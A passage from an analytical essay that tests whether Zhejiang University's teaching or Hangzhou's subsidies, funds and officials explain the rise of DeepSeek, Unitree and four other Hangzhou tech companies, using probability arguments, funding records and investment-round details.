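The claim that these companies would be fewer or weaker without ZJU's training is the hardest to test. People usually support it by noting that three of the six have ZJU founders, which seems like too many to be chance. Judging that requires knowing how common ZJU founders are among comparable Hangzhou start-ups, including little-known ones.

If 30 per cent of those start-ups have a ZJU founder, and a founder's university makes no difference to success, then each of the six has a 30 per cent chance of having a ZJU founder. The chance that none of them does is 0.7⁶, or 11.8 per cent. The chance of exactly one is 6 × 0.3 × 0.7⁵, or 30.3 per cent, because any of the six could be the one. The chance of exactly two is 15 × 0.3² × 0.7⁴, or 32.4 per cent, because there are 15 ways to pick a pair from six. These add up to about 74 per cent, so the chance of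 three or more is about 26 per cent.

| Share of comparable start-ups with a ZJU founder | Chance of three or more among six |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.6% |
| 30% | 26% |
| 50% | 66% |

Three out of six would be striking at 10 per cent, unremarkable at 30 per cent, and what we should expect at 50 per cent.

The rates in the table are only illustrations, and there seems to be no published figure to replace them. The closest source is ZJU's 2019 article, which repeats a description of ZJU as the university with China's highest rate of alumni start-ups but does not give the rate. It gives the number of alumni companies listed on stock markets (6 in 2016, 10 in 2017 and about 10 in 2018), but not the number of companies that alumni founded or the number that other people founded. As a guess, 10 per cent looks too low for technology companies in Hangzhou, where ZJU is the only member of the C9 League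 and enrols tens of thousands of students.

The list of six companies alone cannot show whether ZJU founders succeed more often than others, though actual success rates would help. Suppose Hangzhou had 1,000 comparable start-ups and only these six became famous, three of them with ZJU founders. If 300 of the 1,000 had ZJU founders, 1 per cent of ZJU companies succeeded, against 0.43 per cent of the rest. If 600 had ZJU founders, the rates are 0.5 per cent and 0.75 per cent, and ZJU founders did worse. Telling these cases apart requires data on the 994 companies that are not on the list.

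The calculation also overstates the case for the university because it treats "founded by ZJU people" as a hypothesis chosen before anyone saw the six companies. Commentators saw the list first and then looked for something its members had in common. They could have settled on the founders' ages, home provinces or former employers, and with enough traits to try, three of the companies will probably share one by luck.

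Even if ZJU founders are more common among successful start-ups than among start-ups in general, the university's admissions could explain that as easily as its teaching. Liang's examination score would have got him into Tsinghua, so he was an exceptional student before ZJU taught him anything. The Economist's phrase "attract and foster talent" covers both explanations, but only "foster" refers to training.

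The founder of Unitree, the more valuable of the two robot makers, did not study at ZJU, so Hangzhou did not need the university's training to get a successful robot maker. However, the city would probably not have had Deep Robotics without ZJU's laboratory.

### Networks and reputation

A defender of the university can reply that it can help its graduates without teaching them anything unusual. It puts able people in the same classrooms, gives them a name that employers and investors recognise, and connects them to older graduates with money. A comparison of courses would not measure these benefits.

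ZJU has such networks. It reports more than 140 alumni associations in China and abroad, and in 2019 it launched a start-up fund connected with the entrepreneurship class. According to The Economist, alumni help members of that class find funding, internships and contacts. *Zhejiang University's pioneering efforts to nurture innovation, entrepreneurship* (2025) describes a Hangzhou business park for the head offices of alumni companies, where about 50 media representatives began a tour in April 2025 to learn about the "Zhejiang University model". ZJU's reputation may also be self-reinforcing, since graduates such as Colin Huang, who founded the online retailer Pinduoduo, presumably encourage other ambitious students to apply.

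It is less clear that the three companies used any of this formal system. The ties that demonstrably mattered were personal, between Liang and the classmates who joined him in High-Flyer, between Huang and Chen, and between Zhu and Li Chao.

But accepting this reply means giving up much of the original argument. If ZJU's main contribution was to gather able students in one place, then the AI electives and the tolerance of failure contributed little, and another selective university might have done as well, as Illinois did for Manycore. ZJU's location in Hangzhou could still help explain the companies, but only if its graduates also had some reason to stay in the city or, like Huang, to come back.

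## The argument that Hangzhou's policies explain the companies

Whether graduates stay in Hangzhou or return may depend on how the city treats young companies. Several commentators think local government explains the success of the Six Little Dragons, but they disagree about what it did right. Some credit decades of state direction and subsidy, while others credit officials who help a company when it asks and otherwise leave it alone.

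### Direction or restraint

The Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek, Unitree, and the Six Dragons* (March 2025) argues that the Communist Party underwrote the conditions in which the companies succeeded. The foundation, an American research institute that follows Chinese politics, traces official support back to 2002–2007, when Xi Jinping was Zhejiang's party secretary. The province adopted "Digital Zhejiang", a plan to speed up industrialisation with information technology, and a broader strategy that led to specialised industrial districts. Its spending on research and development more than quadrupled, to 28 billion yuan, and city and district schemes followed.

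The expenditure figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because statistics on research and development normally include companies' own spending, and the economy was growing fast in those years. The oldest of the six companies was also founded only in 2011.

Sixth Tone sums up the case for government restraint with a local catchphrase, "non-interference when unnecessary, fast response when needed". It adds that the region has an entrepreneurial tradition and strong norms about contracts. The Economist says that state planners largely ignored Hangzhou after 1949, which left room for private firms when reforms began in 1978, and that 82 of the city's 100 largest companies are now private. Hangzhou is 45 minutes by train from Shanghai but far from the politicians in Beijing. Zhang Jie, an investor who studied at ZJU, says local officials get things done without asking for favours or fancy dinners.

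These accounts overlap, since a city can pay a company's rent without telling it what to make. They differ mainly on whether officials steered the companies. If officials did, we'd expect them to have picked out these firms, or at least their industries, before the firms succeeded, and to have influenced what the firms built. Otherwise, the companies would have chosen their own products and gone to officials for practical help such as premises.

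### How the instruments work

Hangzhou launched Project Eagle in April 2010 to support technology start-ups. The city identifies promising firms with the help of incubators and accelerators, which give new companies space and advice. It then offers public funding and other help to start-ups founded by university graduates and people returning from overseas. The city renewed the scheme in September 2024.

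Binjiang, the district where Unitree has its headquarters, spends at least 15 per cent of its annual budget on supporting high-tech industries, according to Jamestown. In February 2025 Hangzhou said it would direct more than 15 per cent of its existing industrial policy funds towards advanced and future industries. *China's Emerging AI Hub*, an article by the education company DeepLearning.AI, says that the city puts 15 per cent of its annual fiscal revenue into technology. That would be a much larger commitment, and it may be a misreported version of one of the other two figures. The article also says that ZJU alumni founded four of the six companies, so its numbers may be unreliable.

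Xihu district, where Game Science is based, subsidised or waived rent for digital content companies, including game developers, for up to three years. A studio earns little until it finishes a game, so lower rent lets it work longer on the same savings.

The city also offers founders with doctorates up to 15 million yuan if they move there, according to The Economist. This offer does little to explain the three companies with ZJU founders, since none of those founders is known to have moved to Hangzhou with a doctorate.

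The "chain leader" system is the policy closest to state direction. The city of Changsha started it in 2017, and Zhejiang became the first province to adopt it in 2019. A leading local company serves as "chain master" and coordinates the other firms in an industry's supply chain, while a senior civil servant or the head of an industry association advocates for the industry as "chain leader". Jamestown describes this as extending party-state control over supply chains. But an official who lobbies for an industry may be doing roughly what companies want, which is closer to Sixth Tone's account. There is no evidence that any of the six companies served as a chain master, and five of them already existed by 2019.

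### Who paid for the companies

The local support on record went mainly to the companies that ZJU alumni did not found.

| Company | Founded by ZJU alumni | Local support on record before 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Unitree | No | Project Eagle; probably Binjiang subsidies |
| Game Science | No | Rent relief; reserved office space |
| BrainCo | No | Money for rent |
| Deep Robotics | Yes | None |
| Manycore | Yes | None |
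| DeepSeek | Yes | None |

A company with no recorded support may still have received some, because small grants attract little publicity. Still, the pattern weakens the case for crediting the university and the city together, because they explain all six companies only if each half of the list has a different cause.

#### Unitree, Game Science and BrainCo

Jamestown reports that Unitree was among 1,000 start-ups that Project Eagle supported in "its first five years". If "its" refers to the project, the date can't be right, because those years ended in 2015 and Wang Xingxing founded Unitree in 2016. Unitree may have joined a later group, or "its" may refer to Unitree. Jamestown does not say how much money was involved, and it says only that Unitree "likely" received Binjiang subsidies too. Because the project supported so many companies, the fame of one is little evidence that it was good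 at picking winners.

Most of the investors named in Unitree's May 2026 prospectus are from outside Hangzhou. They include Tencent, the delivery company Meituan and the venture capital firm Sequoia China. The prospectus also lists a Beijing robot industry fund, a fund named after Beijing's Zhongguancun science district, a fund for Shanghai's science and technology centre, and Shenzhen's state-backed investment group. Several shareholders are partnerships registered in Hangzhou, though registration doesn't show whose money they hold. Caixin's *Chinese Robot Maker Unitree's IPO Prospectus Reveals Heavyweight Tech Backers* (2026) also describes a mixture of technology companies and state funds. Public money helped Unitree, but a good part of it seems to have come from rival cities.

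More state money arrived when Unitree listed. According to the share allotment notice in 中国证券报 (2026), the national social security fund took about 141 million yuan of shares, and investment arms of China National Petroleum and China Southern Power Grid took about 136 million each. These are national bodies, and they invested when Unitree was already famous. DeepSeek bought almost the same amount as the social security fund, in a category for large companies that have a strategic partnership with Unitree or hope for long-term cooperation. DeepSeek must keep its shares for three years.

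Game Science is the best example of the city helping a company. Sixth Tone says that rent relief helped the studio survive its first few years, long before *Black Myth: Wukong* made any money. DeepLearning.AI says that when the studio ran out of space, the city found more and kept two buildings vacant for three years in case it needed them. This was unusually generous, but the rent scheme was open to digital content companies generally, and nothing suggests that officials had a say in the game. The help therefore fits the view that officials held back better than the view that they directed the companies.

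BrainCo received an offer of money for rent before it moved to Hangzhou in 2018, according to the same article. Han Bicheng gave slow product development as his reason for moving, but the money may also have mattered. The company was already three years old, so the offer does not explain why it was founded.

#### Deep Robotics and Manycore

Deep Robotics raised its first outside money in 2018 from investors including 银杏谷投资 and 道生资本, 投资者网 reports. No city or provincial fund appears by name among its largest shareholders, though one could hold a smaller stake.

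The company's accounts give a rough idea of the size of any direct grants. 曹 reports a loss of 8.8 million yuan in the first half of 2026, or 18.6 million without one-off items, so those items added about 9.8 million yuan. Chinese companies usually count occasional government grants as one-off items, along with others such as gains on financial investments. Unless large one-off losses offset them, these grants were probably under 4 per cent of the half-year's revenue of 259 million yuan. The figure leaves out regular grants and doesn't cover the company's early years, when a small sum would have mattered more.

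Public money reached Deep Robotics much more clearly through orders, since many of its customers are state-owned enterprises and government bodies. An order differs from a subsidy because the buyer gets a robot that it presumably wants. But a state that favors new technology may buy robots earlier and in larger numbers than private firms would. Such purchases could be the state's most important contribution to the company, although there is no sign that Hangzhou's own government was the main buyer.

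Fortune names two large investment firms, IDG Capital and Hillhouse Investment, among Manycore's earlier backers. The company also had revenue of 820 million yuan in 2025 and has customers in more than 200 countries. No city or provincial investment in it is publicly known.

There may have been more local money than these records show. Sun (2026), writing for the Cheung Kong Graduate School of Business, says that Hangzhou's policy-backed and industrial funds exceed hundreds of billions of yuan and have backed "several" of the six. She doesn't say which ones or how much the funds invested.

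#### DeepSeek

DeepSeek is a poor example of state finance because it refused outside money. According to 金融界, Liang turned investors away while High-Flyer was funding the company because he expected them to interfere with its strategy and push for early products and a stock market listing.

When Liang did accept investors, he kept control. He put in about 20 billion yuan of the 51 billion in the first round, which closed in June 2026. Tencent added about 10 billion, and the battery maker CATL about 5 billion. All the outside investors except the national AI fund had to invest without voting rights through a partnership that Liang managed, and none could sell for five years. The national fund, the main state investor, contributed about 0.98 billion. 金融界 reports that quite a few other state-backed investors and insurers were unable to invest.

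They had a better chance in the second round, which raised 105.5 billion yuan. Two accounts of it, published in October and November 2026, give the details:

- Tencent and CATL each invested 10 billion yuan, according to 郭文青 (2026), in *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？*. The investors' money again went into a holding partnership without votes in DeepSeek. That partnership has 31 new partners and owns 17.265 per cent of the company.
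- State investors supplied about 27 per cent of the money, against 2 per cent in the first round. These figures come from The Information's *Behind DeepSeek's $16 Billion Funding*, as relayed by the technology site 智东西 (2026), in *刚刚，梁文锋千亿融资细节曝光*. China Mobile, China Telecom, China Life and two state-backed financial firms each put in between 2 and 8 billion yuan.

State investors contributed roughly 28 billion yuan in the second round, up from 1 billion in the first. Their share of the partnership amounts to just under 5 per cent of DeepSeek. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026) ranks China Mobile and an affiliate of CITIC Securities just behind Tencent and CATL among the contributors.

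The first of this state money arrived about 17 months after R1 made DeepSeek famous, so it can't have caused that success. It also isn't Hangzhou's money. The state investors named in these accounts are national companies and funds, and the only city government mentioned is Hefei's, in neighbouring Anhui province, which 金融界 listed among the expected investors in September.

Hangzhou's government celebrates DeepSeek as a local miracle, but Jamestown says in a note that the company's most important operations "likely" take place in Beijing. Many of DeepSeek's researchers studied in Beijing, at Tsinghua and Peking universities, which fits that suggestion but doesn't settle where they work, because graduates move. The company is registered in Hangzhou, where Liang built High-Flyer, the fund that paid for it. If most of the research happens in Beijing, Hangzhou's rents, vouchers and helpful officials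 could have done little for the people who designed the models. They might still have helped High-Flyer, but no one has shown that they did.

Jamestown also dates DeepSeek's founding to 2019, the year Hangzhou began to fund basic AI research. The company was actually founded in 2023, so the two events did not coincide.

### Why Hangzhou and not Nanjing or Jinan

Sixth Tone points out that subsidies for technology companies are common across China. If other cities also help start-ups with money and premises, those policies alone can't explain why the six companies appeared in Hangzhou.

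Jiangsu, where a state-backed newspaper had raised the same question, is also prosperous and close to Shanghai, and like Zhejiang it has one of the nine C9 League universities, in Nanjing. So wealth, location and an elite university don't distinguish Hangzhou from its neighbour. Local media in Jinan asked what their city could learn, assuming that Hangzhou did something another city could copy. Hangzhou could also have been lucky, and six companies are few enough for luck to matter a good deal.

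Yao Yang, an economist at Peking University, told The Economist that Hangzhou's mix is hard to replicate. The magazine added that talent tends to gather in a few places. This is a reply to the objection that such subsidies are common, because the same rent waiver may achieve more in a city that already has skilled engineers and experienced investors. But the reply is hard to test. If only Hangzhou has the full mix, no other city can show what would happen without one of the ingredients.

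Defenders of the policies can also argue that they work indirectly. Chen Li, a researcher at the Beijing think tank Anbound, told Sun that government funds "crowd in" private capital. Typically, a government puts up part of a fund's money and a professional manager raises the rest from private investors. Because the public money reduces their risk, private investors may back companies they would otherwise have thought too uncertain. Chen thinks this filled a gap in early-stage funding for difficult technologies.

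If a city invests in a fund and the fund invests in a start-up, the start-up's list of shareholders will show only the fund. Some of Deep Robotics' 1.5 billion yuan may have come from Hangzhou in this way. To show that the policy mattered, one would have to trace the money behind the funds that invested in the company and find out whether private investors would have backed it anyway. At DeepSeek, the state invested after private investors did, the reverse of the order in Chen's account.

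#### Alibaba

Unlike Nanjing and Jinan, Hangzhou has Alibaba, the online retail and cloud computing company that Jack Ma founded there in 1999. It has attracted engineers from across China for more than two decades, and some of them presumably leave to join younger firms. Its cloud business provides computing power to start-ups. For nearly ten years, Alibaba has also run a research centre with ZJU that takes in students and young researchers and helps them find jobs in industry.

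Xu Tianchen, an economist at the Economist Intelligence Unit, goes further, telling Sun that many of the six companies' founding teams "emerged directly from the Alibaba orbit". None of the six lead founders has a reported Alibaba background. Xu may still be right about their less prominent colleagues, but nobody seems to have counted how many of the companies' engineers once worked for Alibaba.

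Alibaba's influence on the supply of engineers is still quite plausible. It supports the restraint account more than the direction account, since Alibaba is a private company whose growth local officials allowed and perhaps assisted. However, that restraint was local. Ma disappeared from public view in 2020 after criticising the national financial regulator, and did not return to favour until Xi's February 2025 meeting with business leaders.

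### What the city has done since 2025

Hangzhou responded quickly once the six companies became famous. In early February 2025 the party secretaries of all 13 of its districts and counties presented their goals for the year, and many of the goals referred to the Six Little Dragons. All six companies existed by July 2023, and R1 appeared in January 2025, so measures adopted after those dates can't have contributed to the companies' founding or R1's release. Comparing Hangzhou's present policies with another city's therefore can't explain DeepSeek's success, because that success influenced the policies.

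Computing power is the largest of the new efforts. The local newspaper 都市快报 (2026), in *“六小龙”横空出世一年半 杭州悄悄布下了哪些棋？*, put the city's AI computing capacity at 57 EFLOPS in July 2026, with a target of 75 by the end of the year. One EFLOPS is a billion billion (10¹⁸) calculations a second. Nvidia rates its A100 processor at up to 312 trillion calculations a second at a precision common in AI work, so the 10,000 that High-Flyer owned in 2023 come to about 3.1 EFLOPS. The city's total is perhaps 18 times as large, but the newspaper doesn't give the precision behind its figure, and the same chips can do more calculations a second at a lower precision.

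Smaller companies can get computing vouchers, which work as a discount on computing services. The districts add their own terms. Binjiang pays half the value of a contract with a local computing centre, while Shangcheng pays up to 30 per cent, with a limit of 20 million yuan per company. Gongshu, where DeepSeek is based, has two large computing clusters that the local steel group helped to build, one of them with Alibaba at a cost of 15.8 billion yuan.

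On 1 May 2026, Hangzhou also brought into force what 都市快报 calls China's first local law on "embodied intelligence" robots, which use AI to perceive and act in the physical world. The law is meant to guide the industry's development and set minimum standards. An action plan sets a target of more than 50 billion yuan in industrial output from the robot supply chain in 2027. The newspaper also reports that the city's robot "cluster" had output of 106.8 billion yuan in 2025. That is already about twice the target, so the two figures must cover different companies or activities.

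Binjiang now has a national centre where robot makers can test designs before mass production, and Unitree's prospectus lists a stake in a company set up to run such a centre in Hangzhou. Such centres could well help Unitree and Deep Robotics in future, but the city built them years after both companies began selling robots.
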